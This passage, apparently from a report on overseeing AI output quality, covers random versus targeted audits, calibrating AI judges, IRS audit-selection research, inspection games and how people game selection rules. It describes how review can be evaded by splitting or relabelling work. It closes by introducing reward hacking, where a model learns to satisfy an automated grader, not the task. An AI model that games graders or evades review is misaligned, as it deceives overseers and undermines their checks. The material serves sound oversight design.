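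Auditing a larger sample also can't resolve disagreement about what counts as an error. The three people who read Koomullil's texts used the same written instructions, but their labels implied research totals of $10.1 billion, $11.3 billion and $14.0 billion. This spread was 2.7 times the width of the confidence interval. Before paying for more audits, an operator should have several reviewers judge the same outputs and discuss their disagreements.

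### Estimates from an AI judge

An AI judge can check every output, which removes the need for sampling but introduces the judge's own errors. Let F be the true failure rate, d the chance that the judge flags a failure, and a the chance that it flags a sound output. The share of outputs that it flags is

m = d × F + a × (1 − F)

Rearranging this gives the corrected failure rate:

F = (m − a) / (d − a)

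Suppose a judge flags 80% of failures and 3% of sound answers. In the running example, it would flag 160 failures and 294 sound answers, or 4.54% of all outputs. Counting every flagged output as a failure would give an estimate more than twice the true failure rate. The correction gives (4.54 − 3) / (80 − 3) = 2%, which matches the true rate.

The operator has to estimate d and the false alarm rate, a, from human labels. When failures are rare, the estimated number of failures is very sensitive to a. If the operator took a to be 4% instead of 3%, it would estimate 71 failures a day instead of 200, and if it took a to be 2%, it would estimate 326. To measure a 3% false alarm rate to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 1,100 sound answers.

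Choi and colleagues calculated when this method needs fewer human labels than a simple random audit of the same precision. Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven, making 56 pairings. Only six pairings saved human labels on text questions, and none did on questions with images. The best result came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, for which a random audit would need 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the answer key on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it as a judge would take four times as many human labels as a random audit.

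Even these figures rest on two assumptions that favour the judge, namely that it can evaluate unlimited outputs and that the operator can easily find the right mix of correct and wrong answers for calibration. After including the cost of running the judge, each of the six successful pairings saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairings.

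A judge can be more useful if the operator treats its verdicts as predictions and corrects them with a random sample, as in active inference. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of outputs that a human should also rate when the judge rates all of them:

human share = √[(judge cost / human cost) × E / (V − E)]

E is the average squared difference between the judge's rating and the human's, and V is the variance of the human ratings. If the judge costs 1% as much as a person and E is a quarter of V, people should rate about 5.8% of the outputs. If E is about as large as V, the operator should ignore the judge.

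This test is hard to pass when failures are rare. At a 2% failure rate, V is 0.0196, so a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts helps only if it is wrong on fewer than about 2% of outputs. The judge in the example catches 80% of failures but is wrong on 3.3% of outputs, so it fails the test.

The operator can fix this by giving the verdicts less weight. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* multiplies each AI prediction by a coefficient between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize unexplained variance. For the judge in the example, the best coefficient is about 0.35, so each flag counts as roughly a third of a failure. This reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by about 27%. With the same judge, the formula for F would require about 2.6 times as many labels as a simple random audit, even with the ideal mix of calibration examples.

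Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of Claude 2.1. Their method reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget, but another AI model supplied the expensive ratings in place of people. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, combining those labels with an AI judge's ratings still helped. Sending the most uncertain cases to people added little, because the judge's estimated uncertainty hardly varied between cases.

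The correction is especially important when an operator compares two groups of outputs, such as those from an old and a new model. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied similar comparisons by having 18 language models repeat 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science. When they used 100 human labels alone, they wrongly found a difference in about 10% of cases where none existed. Adding uncorrected AI labels raised this to 30–40%. Statistical corrections brought false findings back to the intended level, but made the tests miss real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. An operator that uses a corrected judge may therefore still need many human labels to detect a modest change in the failure rate. The operator should also measure the judge's error rates separately for each model version, because a judge that detects the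 old model's mistakes may miss the new one's.

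## How much of the budget should go to random audits?

Each random audit replaces a targeted review that would have been more likely to find a failure. If the operator in the running example moves 100 of the 500 daily reviews to random audits, reviewers find about 91 failures a day instead of 100. They find 90 among the top 400 answers and, on average, about one in the audits. The operator finds about nine fewer failures a day but gets information about the other 9,600 answers.

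One day of audits provides little of that information. To estimate a failure rate p to within a fraction r of its value, with 95% confidence, the operator needs roughly

number of random audits = (1.96 / r)² × (1 − p) / p

In the example, the residual failure rate is 1.15%. Estimating it to within half its value (r = 0.5) takes about 1,325 audits, or 13 days at 100 a day. Even then, the operator knows only that targeted review misses between 55 and 165 failures a day. Estimating the rate to within a quarter of its value would take about 5,300 audits.

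| Random audits a day | Top-scoring answers reviewed a day | Failures found a day | Days to estimate the residual rate to within half its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100 | Not possible |
| 25 | 475 | about 98 | 57 |
| 50 | 450 | about 96 | 28 |
| 100 | 400 | about 91 | 13 |

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every failure and that the 10 failures ranked between 401 and 500 are evenly spread. If reviewers recognised only 60% of failures, the estimate would take about 2,200 audits instead of 1,325.

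Whether the operator does 25, 50 or 100 random audits a day, it gives up the chance to catch about 120 failures in total before it has an estimate of this precision. The daily number mainly determines how long the operator waits. A wait of 57 days makes sense only if the AI system stays much the same throughout.

### Scores that learn only from what they select

Random audits also provide training data that targeted reviews can't. When a score determines which outputs people review, it also determines which outcomes they learn, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. Reviewers see sound answers that the score wrongly rates as risky, so retraining can correct those mistakes. But nobody reviews the failures it wrongly rates as safe, so retraining has no evidence of them and the score keeps making the same mistake. If an organisation treats unreviewed answers as sound when it retrains,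 it makes this worse by teaching the scoring model that those failures are safe.

Suppose the company in the running example launches a product, and the AI system answers 200 questions a day about it, 40 of them wrongly. The score's training data included no such questions, and all 200 answers are scored among the 8,000 safest, where they account for all 40 failures. They fail 20% of the time, as often as the 500 highest-scoring answers, but reviewers who choose answers by score never see them. With 100 random audits a day, reviewers would see about two of these answers daily and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the failures within a week.

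According to Henderson and colleagues, the IRS avoids this loop by training its long-standing scoring system only on random audits and leaving out the results of its targeted audits, which it calls operational audits. This keeps the training data representative but discards a lot of information. In their own experiment, adding non-random audits to the training data helped. An organisation can therefore train on both kinds of review, as long as it continues the random audits.

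Some of the IRS's newer models look for unusual patterns in current tax returns and don't always use the results of past audits. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the agency's inspector general (TIGTA) recommended using those results to refine the models. It suggested looking at problems that the model had not flagged but examiners had added to an audit. If these regularly led to tax changes, the IRS could teach the model to look for them. People who review AI outputs could similarly record kinds of failure that the score did not predict. This would improve the score only for outputs that somebody reads, so it can't replace random audits of the rest.

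### Combining targeted and random tax audits

Henderson and colleagues used the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test several ways of combining the two aims. Each year's data covered between about 12,800 and 15,600 tax returns, with 500 pieces of information about each return. They ran the experiment 20 times, each time with a different random 80% of the returns available for selection. Each selection rule had a budget of 600 audits a year. Audit results arrived a year late, so only the 2006 results were available for choosing returns in 2008. Every rule therefore chose all its audits at random in the first two years.

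A random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted how much extra tax each audit would reveal. The simplest rule, *greedy selection*, was to audit the 600 returns with the highest predictions, then estimate the average underpayment by applying the retrained model to every return.

Under another rule, each audit had a fixed probability of going to a randomly chosen return and otherwise went to the remaining return with the highest prediction. If that probability is 10%, about 60 audits a year are random. Henderson and colleagues estimated the average underpayment under this rule in two ways, one using the model's predictions and the other using only the random audits.

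They also designed a new method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, which leaves most choices to chance but favours returns with high predictions. It works as follows:

1. The model predicts the underpayment on every return. The agency can choose to audit a few of the highest outright.
2. A formula, such as exp(α × prediction), turns each prediction into a weight. When α is close to zero, all returns have nearly the same weight. A larger α favours returns with high predictions.
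3. An algorithm groups returns with similar weights into bins.
4. Each bin receives a probability of selection in proportion to its average weight.
5. For each remaining audit, the agency draws a bin using these probabilities, then picks a return at random from that bin.
6. The agency weights each result by one over its inclusion probability to estimate the average underpayment, then retrains the model.

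If the agency draws m audits in this way, a return's inclusion probability is

π = m × (probability of its bin) / (number of returns in its bin)

The agency can also set a minimum probability for every bin, which limits the weight of any single result.

| Selection rule | Tax recovered over the period | Average error of the estimate (bias) | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that changed little or nothing |
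|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Fixed random share, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Fixed random share, estimate from random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
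| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the percentage error across runs. The confidence intervals for recovered tax overlapped for all the rules except fully random selection, so the test doesn't establish that greedy selection would raise more than Adaptive Bin Sampling. The results also come from the best settings in a larger set of trials, so an agency that had to choose its settings in advance might do somewhat worse.

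Adaptive Bin Sampling has almost no bias, but its estimate for any one year can be far from the truth. The typical error, √(bias² + spread²), is about 19% for greedy selection and 31% and 25% for the two versions of Adaptive Bin Sampling. Averaging several years of estimates favors Adaptive Bin Sampling, because it reduces random variation but not a constant bias. If the bias stays the same and the years are independent, the version with the lower spread matches greedy selection after about two years, and the other version overtakes greedy selection in the fourth.

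By the same measure, combining a fixed random share with a model-based estimate was the most accurate method, with a typical error of about 10%. Henderson and colleagues still consider it unsuitable for many public agencies because its bias is not guaranteed to stay small. They suggest that future work might use a model to make Adaptive Bin Sampling more precise, much as active statistical inference does.

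An operator can also favour risky outputs within its random audits. With the same two score bands as before (70 failures among 1,600 riskier answers and 40 among 8,000 safer ones), the division of the 100 audits also changes how many failures they find:

| Audits from the riskier band | Failures found in 100 audits | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (the same chance for every answer) | 1.1 | 102 |
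| 50% | 2.4 | 92 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 131 |

In this example, splitting the audits evenly between the bands gives riskier answers a higher chance of being audited. This finds twice as many failures as giving every answer the same chance, and it also produces a slightly better estimate.

### Why greedy selection did so well

Greedy selection recovered the most tax even though it did not deliberately explore. Henderson and colleagues think it explored by accident. The model's predictions were often wrong, so the rule selected many returns much like those in a random sample. The mix of returns also changed from year to year, partly because the IRS changed which groups it sampled. The average correction per audited return rose from $2,258 in 2006 to $5,024 in 2014.

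The experiment's design also helped greedy selection by starting it with two years of random audits, so its first model learned from representative data. A new AI review queue that starts with an untested score lacks such data. Its operator could collect some by choosing all reviews at random for a short period before using the score.

Accidental exploration is less likely when predictions are more stable, or when cases are chosen from a much larger population. Henderson and colleagues ran a second test on US census survey data, which changed less over time than the tax data. The task was to find people with high incomes using 122 other facts about them. The best rule added a bonus to predictions on which the trees in the random forest disagreed, so it selected some uncertain cases by design. Adaptive Bin Sampling, with its settings unchanged from the tax test, achieved 91–94% of that rule's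 result and kept its bias close to zero. A fixed random share of 40% also did better than a share of 20%, which suggests that exploration can sometimes improve later choices enough to make up for its immediate losses.

The bonus for uncertainty was less useful for tax returns. It led the rule to audit more people with high incomes, whose underpayments are harder to predict, but the rule recovered no more tax than greedy selection. Its estimate of the average underpayment was also biased by 15.3%. Choosing uncertain outputs is therefore not a substitute for choosing some at random.

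For AI outputs, greedy selection is most dangerous when the score is accurate on familiar failures but far too low for failures in a new group, such as questions about a new product. The wrong answers about that product would all stay near the bottom of the list, where ordinary noise in the score wouldn't move them up enough to reach a reviewer. Noise helps more when failures lie close to the cutoff.

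### The shrinking US random sample

The IRS runs its random audits through a separate programme, the National Research Program, which selects returns within groups based on income, self-employment and tax credits. GAO's *Tax Gap* shows how far the research sample has shrunk:

| Tax year | Research audits, approximately | How the IRS chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Random within groups |
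| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | Random within groups |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only cases needed to estimate improper payments |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | Random within groups, with an updated design |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half by the old method and half with AI |
| 2020 | 1,500 | With AI |
| 2021 | 4,000 | With AI |

The IRS described the 2016 cut as a temporary way to save money while it redesigned the programme. By 2024, officials expected the annual sample to stay at 4,000.

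In the redesigned programme, AI models predict each return's risk and the likely change in tax. The IRS then draws two samples. The first has 1,500 returns and is intended to represent all taxpayers. The IRS groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or recently unseen kinds of underpayment, then selects at random within each group, so every return has a chance of selection. The second sample has 2,500 returns and concentrates on those likely to produce a large change in tax.

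If the old and new methods were equally precise per audit, cutting a representative sample from 14,200 returns to 1,500 would make the margin of error about three times as wide. Better grouping of returns could offset some of this loss, but IRS officials told GAO that they expect the overall estimate to be less certain. The loss of precision is worse for particular groups. The old sample included more than 2,500 returns that claimed the earned income tax credit, whereas the new one has included fewer than 500 a year. Small samples also make it harder to compare examiners and estimate what they miss, because fewer examiners audit enough similar returns. The IRS is exploring whether it can supplement the smaller samples with data from operational audits.

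In 2019 the IRS ran the old and new methods side by side, a good way to compare them, but it stopped using the old method after that year, before the results were available. According to GAO's later updates to *Tax Gap*, the IRS wrote a plan for evaluating the new process in October 2024 and had completed most of the missing documentation for its models by August 2025. But in May 2025 its work on a procedure for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities.

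The evidence on operational audits is also incomplete. TIGTA found that the IRS had tested its AI selection models before using them but had no adequate process for checking whether they still outperformed the older methods. In a pilot, a new model for selecting individual returns produced more additional tax per hour of audit work but also led to more audits that changed nothing. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy it.

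Both kinds of audit are now short of staff. The IRS started 30% fewer individual audits in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024, according to Don't Mess With Taxes, a blog that summarised a later inspector general's report. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, IRS officials warned that fewer audits would leave too little data to train new models or retrain old ones after a change in tax law. The IRS's research unit had also lost 63 employees who supported its AI work.

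Bell (2026) reports in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* that the IRS was due to publish an estimate of unpaid tax for 2023 in autumn 2025. The estimate was still unpublished on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The most recent estimate, for 2022, is $696 billion before late payments and enforcement, and $606 billion after them. Without newer estimates, it is harder to judge whether people have paid less of the tax they owe since the staff cuts.

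### Setting the number of random audits

An operator should decide how many random audits it needs before setting their share of the budget. The number depends on the failure rate, the precision required and the time available, but hardly at all on how many outputs the AI system produces. Completing the 1,325 audits in the running example within two weeks takes about 95 a day. That is 19% of a budget of 500 reviews a day, but less than 2% of a budget of 5,000. A general rule such as "audit 10% at random" would give a small team too few audits and a large one more than it needs for this estimate.

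The precision target should be relative to the failure rate. Henderson and colleagues note that US government guidance from 2018 called for agencies to estimate their rates of improper payments to within 3 percentage points. An operator with a residual failure rate of 1.15% could meet that standard with about 50 audits but would have little idea whether the true rate was 0.5% or 3%. The target should also reflect how the operator will use the result. An operator that wants separate estimates for several languages or types of task needs a full sample for each one, because spreading 1,325 audits across ten groups would leave far too few in each.

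Teams with large budgets give up less by replacing targeted reviews with random audits, because their last targeted reviews find few failures. In the running example, the last 100 targeted reviews find 10 failures. If the daily budget were 2,000 reviews, the last 100 would find no more than about four. With a very small budget, each random audit replaces a review of one of the riskiest outputs. Random audits also provide more information when failures are common. At a residual failure rate of 10%, the operator would need only about 140 audits to estimate that rate to within half its true value.

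The value of finding new failures is harder to calculate, but an operator can estimate how often they would have to occur to justify the audits. Suppose the fault that produces 40 wrong answers a day about the new product would last 30 days before customers' complaints exposed it. If random audits let the operator find and fix it in a week, they prevent 23 × 40 = 920 wrong answers. The audits also cause the operator to miss about nine other failures a day, so the gains offset the losses if such a fault occurs about once every 100 days. This calculation treats all failures as equally harmful and assumes that the operator recognises the pattern from only two or three examples.

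Faults of this kind are most likely after a change, so the random share needn't stay constant. After a model update or the launch of a new type of task, an operator could raise the number of random audits from 100 to 300 a day and have the 1,325 results in four or five days. If existing reviewers did the extra audits, each one would displace a targeted review with at least a 10% chance of finding a failure, so it might be better to bring in temporary reviewers. Once the failure rate appeared stable, the operator could return to fewer audits and pool their results over a longer period.

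An operator should be slow to reduce the random share to zero, even after months without surprises, because random audits provide the evidence needed to notice that conditions have changed. Losing that evidence would be worse than spending a little reviewer time on a small continuing sample.

### The burden on people who did nothing wrong

The main objection to random tax audits is that they trouble people who have paid what they owe. They are also unusually demanding, because examiners check the return almost line by line, whereas operational audits focus on specific issues. In the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, Adaptive Bin Sampling produced about 93 fewer fruitless audits (those that changed the tax owed by less than $200) out of 600 a year than fully random selection. So an agency could probably avoid much of the extra burden by favouring risky returns in its random sample. It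 would still need to audit some people who appear honest, and GAO notes that more detailed estimates of unpaid tax would require more of these audits.

The objection has less force for most AI outputs. A chatbot user isn't delayed if a reviewer reads the answer the next day. But random audits may still expose private conversations to a stranger or, if they happen before release, delay correct work. An operator can limit these problems by auditing after release where mistakes are reversible and by removing personal details the reviewer doesn't need.

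Targeted reviews also fall on people who did nothing wrong, and can fall on some groups much more often than others. Giving everyone the same chance of a random audit spreads the burden evenly. Favouring risky cases means fewer needless audits overall, but people wrongly scored as risky will face more of them.

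## What happens when the selection rule can be gamed?

Random audits find failures that a score misses by accident, but a score can also miss failures because somebody is gaming it. *Gaming* means changing the information a selection rule uses in order to avoid review, without reducing the underlying failures. For example, a taxpayer might underreport income to stay just below an audit threshold, or an engineer might describe a risky code change as routine. People start gaming a rule only once it affects them, so a score that looks accurate on old data can become less accurate after an organisation starts using it.

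### Why inspectors choose at random

Game theorists study this problem as an *inspection game*. An inspector has too few inspections to cover every occasion, and an inspectee gains by breaking a rule when the inspector is absent. If the inspector always comes on Monday, the inspectee breaks the rule on Tuesday. The inspector should then switch to Tuesday, and the inspectee to another day. Because the other side can exploit any fixed plan, both choose at random in equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its plan alone.

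An inspectee who can watch the inspector and count the visits can exploit equal inspection probabilities. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) derives the right probabilities for this case. Suppose the inspector has one visit to make in five working days and always catches a violation in progress. The inspectee plans one violation, and the penalty equals the gain from getting away with it. If each day had a 1 in 5 chance of a visit, the inspectee could wait for the visit and break the rule afterwards, which would succeed in four weeks out of five. The paper's formula instead gives each of the first four days a 1 in 6 chance and the last day a 1 in 3 chance, which lowers the inspectee's average gain from 80% of the value of a successful violation to 67%.

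An inspector can do better still by committing to the random schedule in advance. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, use the term "leadership" for when the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. In von Stengel's model, an inspectee who faces such a commitment obeys the rule while any inspections remain, then breaks it freely once they run out.

A review team should therefore avoid revealing that it has used up its budget for the day. One way is to select each output independently with a fixed probability, so that past selections don't help anyone predict future ones. The workload then varies a little. An operator aiming for 100 random audits among 9,600 answers would get between about 80 and 120 on most days.

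### When a check deters

Choosing at random removes the safe days, but it deters nobody if the chance of a check is too small. The basic condition for deterrence is

chance of detection × loss when caught > gain from gaming

The loss includes the benefit that the person was about to receive as well as any penalty.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) applies this condition to people who change the information a scoring system uses. In its example, a lender scores applicants on income, a credential and the assets they report. For an applicant who falls just short of acceptance, faking the asset report would take 0.2 in effort or money, while earning the credential would take 0.6. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so the stake is 2.

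| Share of reports checked | Cost of faking, including the expected loss | Cost of honest improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 | 0.6 | The applicant fakes |
| 20% | 0.2 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.6 | Faking no longer pays |
| 40% | 0.2 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.6 | The applicant earns the credential |

Faking saves 0.4, so the lender needs a detection rate of 0.4 / 2 = 20%. Checks at 5% would cost the lender money without changing this applicant's choice. The lender also has to check income figures. If it checked 20% of asset reports and no income figures, the applicant would inflate the income figure instead, for 0.3.

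In the running example, 100 random audits among the 9,600 lower-scoring answers give each answer about a 1% chance of review. By the same arithmetic, the loss when caught would have to be about 96 times the gain from gaming to deter it, or 160 times if reviewers recognise only 60% of the failures they see. A random sample large enough to measure failures can therefore be far too small to deter them. Without any random audits, an output that scores low enough has no chance of review, so no penalty would be large enough.

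### Why some gaming remains at the optimum

People differ in how much they would lose if caught faking, and a professional who could lose a licence has more to fear from a check than someone who can reapply under another name. Suppose 100 applicants would each save 0.4 by faking. If caught, 60 of them would lose 4, 30 would lose 2, and 10 would lose 0.8. Suppose also that each faker deterred saves the lender $2,000 and each percentage point of checking costs $1,000.

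| Share checked | Fakers deterred | Savings | Cost of checks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | $120,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| 20% | 90 | $180,000 | $20,000 | $160,000 |
| 50% | 100 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

The lender in this invented case should stop at 20% and accept ten fakers. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove more generally that when auditing is costly and one audit rate applies to everybody, the best rate usually deters the people with the most to lose but not the rest. An operator therefore can't conclude that it audits too little just because its audits find some gaming.

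More checking can also do harm. If audits sometimes flag honest people by mistake, raising the audit rate beyond what deters gaming only adds false accusations. In the simplest version of the model, decision accuracy and overall welfare both peak at the lowest audit rate that deters gaming.

A lender can check less often if it raises the penalty, because someone considering faking responds only to the expected penalty. A 10% chance of losing 4 deters as well as a 20% chance of losing 2. But an honest person who is wrongly accused suffers the whole penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that ignores this harm will choose the harshest penalty allowed and as few checks as possible, while a planner who counts it will choose a milder penalty and more checks.

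Their results come from theory and simulated populations, so the numbers don't predict how real applicants would behave.

### Auditing the claims that pay

People usually game a selection rule in one direction. Applicants for benefits, for example, may understate their savings but have no reason to overstate them. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study how an agency should divide its audits when people choose what to report about themselves. The agency commits to an audit probability for each possible report. If several patterns of behaviour are consistent with those probabilities, Das and colleagues assume that people settle on the one that is worst for the agency.

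In the paper's smallest example, half the people belong to a low group that receives a payment of 1 and half to a high group that receives 2. Anyone caught falsely claiming to be in the high group pays a penalty of 4. For someone in the low group, a false claim is worth 2 − 4p on average, where p is the audit probability, and the truth is worth 1, so they gain by lying when p is below 1/4. At exactly 1/4 they are indifferent, and the agency's payoff could be as low as 0.25. Slightly above 1/4 everyone tells the truth, and the agency's payoff rises to almost 1.88. An agency that is unsure of the threshold should therefore err toward a higher audit probability.

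Nobody gains by falsely claiming the low payment, so the best policy never audits that claim. In simulations with up to 200 groups, claims to higher payments received more audits. Raising the penalty let the agency audit less, and the best policy again allowed some lying. When most people truly belonged to the top group, for example, the best policy let everyone claim to be in it, because enforcing the truth would have required auditing many honest people. The model assumes that an audit always reveals a lie and that the penalty is at least as large as the payment.

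In an AI review queue, a producer benefits when its output is rated low-risk. By the reasoning of Das and colleagues, an operator should therefore look hardest at low scores that depend on something the producer controls, such as a description of the task. Targeted review instead concentrates on outputs with high scores, so it overlooks those that were successfully passed off as safe. An operator could correct for this by giving a higher chance of random audit to outputs whose low score rests mainly on the producer's own account.

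### What to announce and what to keep secret

Inspectors can publish how often they check without publishing when. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a firm that reports a performance figure to a regulator in 12 rounds. In the tests below, the regulator audits four of the rounds and flags a report that differs from the true value by more than the margin of error for the firm's sample.

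| What the simulated firm does | What it knows about the schedule | Result over 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates by 5 points in every round | Nothing | Always caught |
| Overstates by 5 points, but only in unaudited rounds | The exact rounds | Never caught |
| Guesses the audited rounds and is honest in those | Only how the regulator draws them | Always caught |
| Overstates by 5 points in every round and reports on a smaller sample | Nothing | Never caught |

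The schedule in the first three rows was random, but that gave no protection when the firm learned the chosen rounds beforehand. A rule that increases audits after a suspicious result also failed, because the firm was honest in every audited round and never triggered it.

In the last row, the firm instead cuts its sample from 1,000 cases to 100. This widens the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 10, so an overstatement of 5 points falls within it. More frequent audits would not help. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed the firm at the first audit, but this rule would also flag a firm that honestly had few cases to report. Producers of AI work could similarly keep short or incomplete logs, leaving reviewers too little evidence to reject the work.

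Burnat and Davidson wrote these strategies themselves and gave the firm no costs or rewards. Their benchmark can show what an audit rule would miss, but not how often real firms would try to exploit the rule.

It is usually best to publish the audit rate and keep secret only which cases will be audited. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that people respond to the rate they believe is in force, so if they underestimate a hidden rate, the operator runs audits that deter less than they could.

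This advice changes when the budget is too small to deter anyone. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) explains why with an example of police on a road. Suppose police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth $20 to a driver. If the fine is $300 and drivers don't know where the police are, the expected fine for speeding is $30, so nobody speeds. If the fine is only $100, the expected fine is $10 and everyone speeds. The police would then do better to announce which 10 miles they are watching, since drivers will at least slow down there.

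Lazear's main subject is school tests. Telling students exactly what a test will cover encourages them to ignore everything else. But students who find learning very hard may study nothing if the test could cover anything, so an exact list works better for them. Students who learn easily do better with a less specific description of the test, which gives them a reason to study the whole subject.

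Police sometimes concentrate their effort on people or places chosen at random. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that short periods of intense, publicised policing can be part of the best strategy, even if those targeted are no worse than others. They found support for the theory in Belgian police traffic data. In the lender's example, checking 5% of all applicants deters nobody, but the lender could pick a quarter of applicants at random, tell them that they face a 20% chance of a check, and deter that quarter with the same number of checks.

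An operator with few reviewers faces the same choice between spreading audits evenly and concentrating them. If a small uniform chance of audit won't change anyone's behaviour, the operator can announce that people will review every output of one especially harmful type. It would still need some secret random audits of other outputs, because producers could otherwise infer from the announcement which outputs nobody reviews.

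### Cleaner air on monitored days

The clearest field evidence of gaming comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many local sites measure airborne particles only one day in six, which costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA publishes the coming year's dates on its website. A random schedule would be harder to predict but also harder to administer.

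Ground monitors record nothing on the days they are off, so Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013. Around sites on the six-day schedule, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Natural causes are unlikely to follow a six-day cycle. There was no such gap around sites that measured pollution every day, and the gap disappeared when a six-day monitor closed.

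The response was much stronger than average where the stakes were high. A county that exceeds federal limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. If pollution at ground level followed the satellite readings, a monitor in a county near the limit would have understated the true average by about 6%, so the schedule gave the most misleading results where the EPA most needed accurate ones.

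Local governments may have helped coordinate the response. On days when monitors were running, officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents and businesses to pollute less. Zou also found that the gap came from lower pollution on monitored days, not from extra pollution on the others, so people seem to have cut back briefly when a measurement counted and then returned to normal.

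The satellite passed over once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measured particles in the whole column of air instead of at ground level. These limits make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they don't explain why it would appear only where and when there was a reason to avoid a bad reading.

### Spanish firms below a threshold

People can game predictable thresholds as well as predictable dates. In Spain, a special tax unit with more auditors per taxpayer monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) examined firms' accounts from 1995 to 2007, when the threshold stayed the same. More firms than expected reported revenue just below it. Firms reduced their reported revenue by an average of about €94,000, or 1.6%, and those that moved below the threshold reduced it by an average of between €276,000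 and €520,000.

A firm could get below the threshold by selling less or by hiding sales. The accounts suggest that many hid sales. At the threshold, spending on materials as a share of revenue dropped sharply and the wage share rose. If firms had just produced less, both shares should have moved in the same direction. The bunching was also stronger in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, such as heavy manufacturing. Those sales leave records that auditors can compare, so firms that hide sales in these industries have more reason to avoid extra auditors.

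US workplaces did not respond this way to the injury cutoffs that Johnson and colleagues studied, but those cutoffs were much harder to anticipate than the Spanish threshold, which was public and stayed in place for over a decade.

### How people can game AI review

People who use AI to produce work can often finish sooner by avoiding review. One way to avoid it is to split the work. Suppose a 600-line code change has a 3% chance of causing an incident and is large enough to require human review. If the engineer divides it into six 100-line changes, each has about a 0.5% chance of causing an incident and scores below the cutoff for review. All six can skip review, although the total risk is still about 3%.

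Random audits give only partial protection against splitting. If the operator audits 1% of changes, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one of the six parts is about 6%, up from 1% for the unsplit change. But that reviewer reads only a sixth of the work and could miss a fault in how the parts fit together. Scoring and sampling whole tasks instead of single outputs would deal with both problems. Splitting isn't always gaming, though, since small changes can be easier to test and reverse.

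People can also relabel their work. The language models that Meta tested for its risk score in 2024 read the title and test plan of each change, and an engineer can write both to make the change sound routine. Meta's automatic review system also sets looser risk thresholds for some automated sources than for human engineers, which could tempt an engineer to send a change through one of those sources. Many of the features that people can manipulate are informative when people are honest, so an operator who ignored them all would lose useful information. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue mainly that auditing what people report lets the operator keep using those features.

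The Spanish study suggests a simple test for gaming. An operator can count outputs by score before and after introducing a cutoff. If many more outputs then fall just below the cutoff and many fewer just above it, producers are probably responding to the rule. Random audits of outputs below the cutoff can then show whether producers have reduced the risk or only the score. If the failure rate there has risen, a low score no longer reliably indicates low risk.

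Operators can deter people from avoiding review by requiring extra reviews instead of imposing fines. Suppose avoiding review saves an engineer one hour, and the operator audits 5% of the changes that skip it. A penalty of more than 20 hours of work would remove the temptation. If each review takes the engineer an hour, requiring review of their next 30 changes would be enough. At an audit rate of 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 100 hours. The operator should reserve such penalties for clear cases of misdescribed work, since honest people sometimes misjudge risk.

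### Models that learn to please the grader

An AI model can learn to satisfy a check without anybody intending it. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The developer wants the model to learn to do the task properly, but it may instead learn to do whatever scores well. Both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards proper work, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

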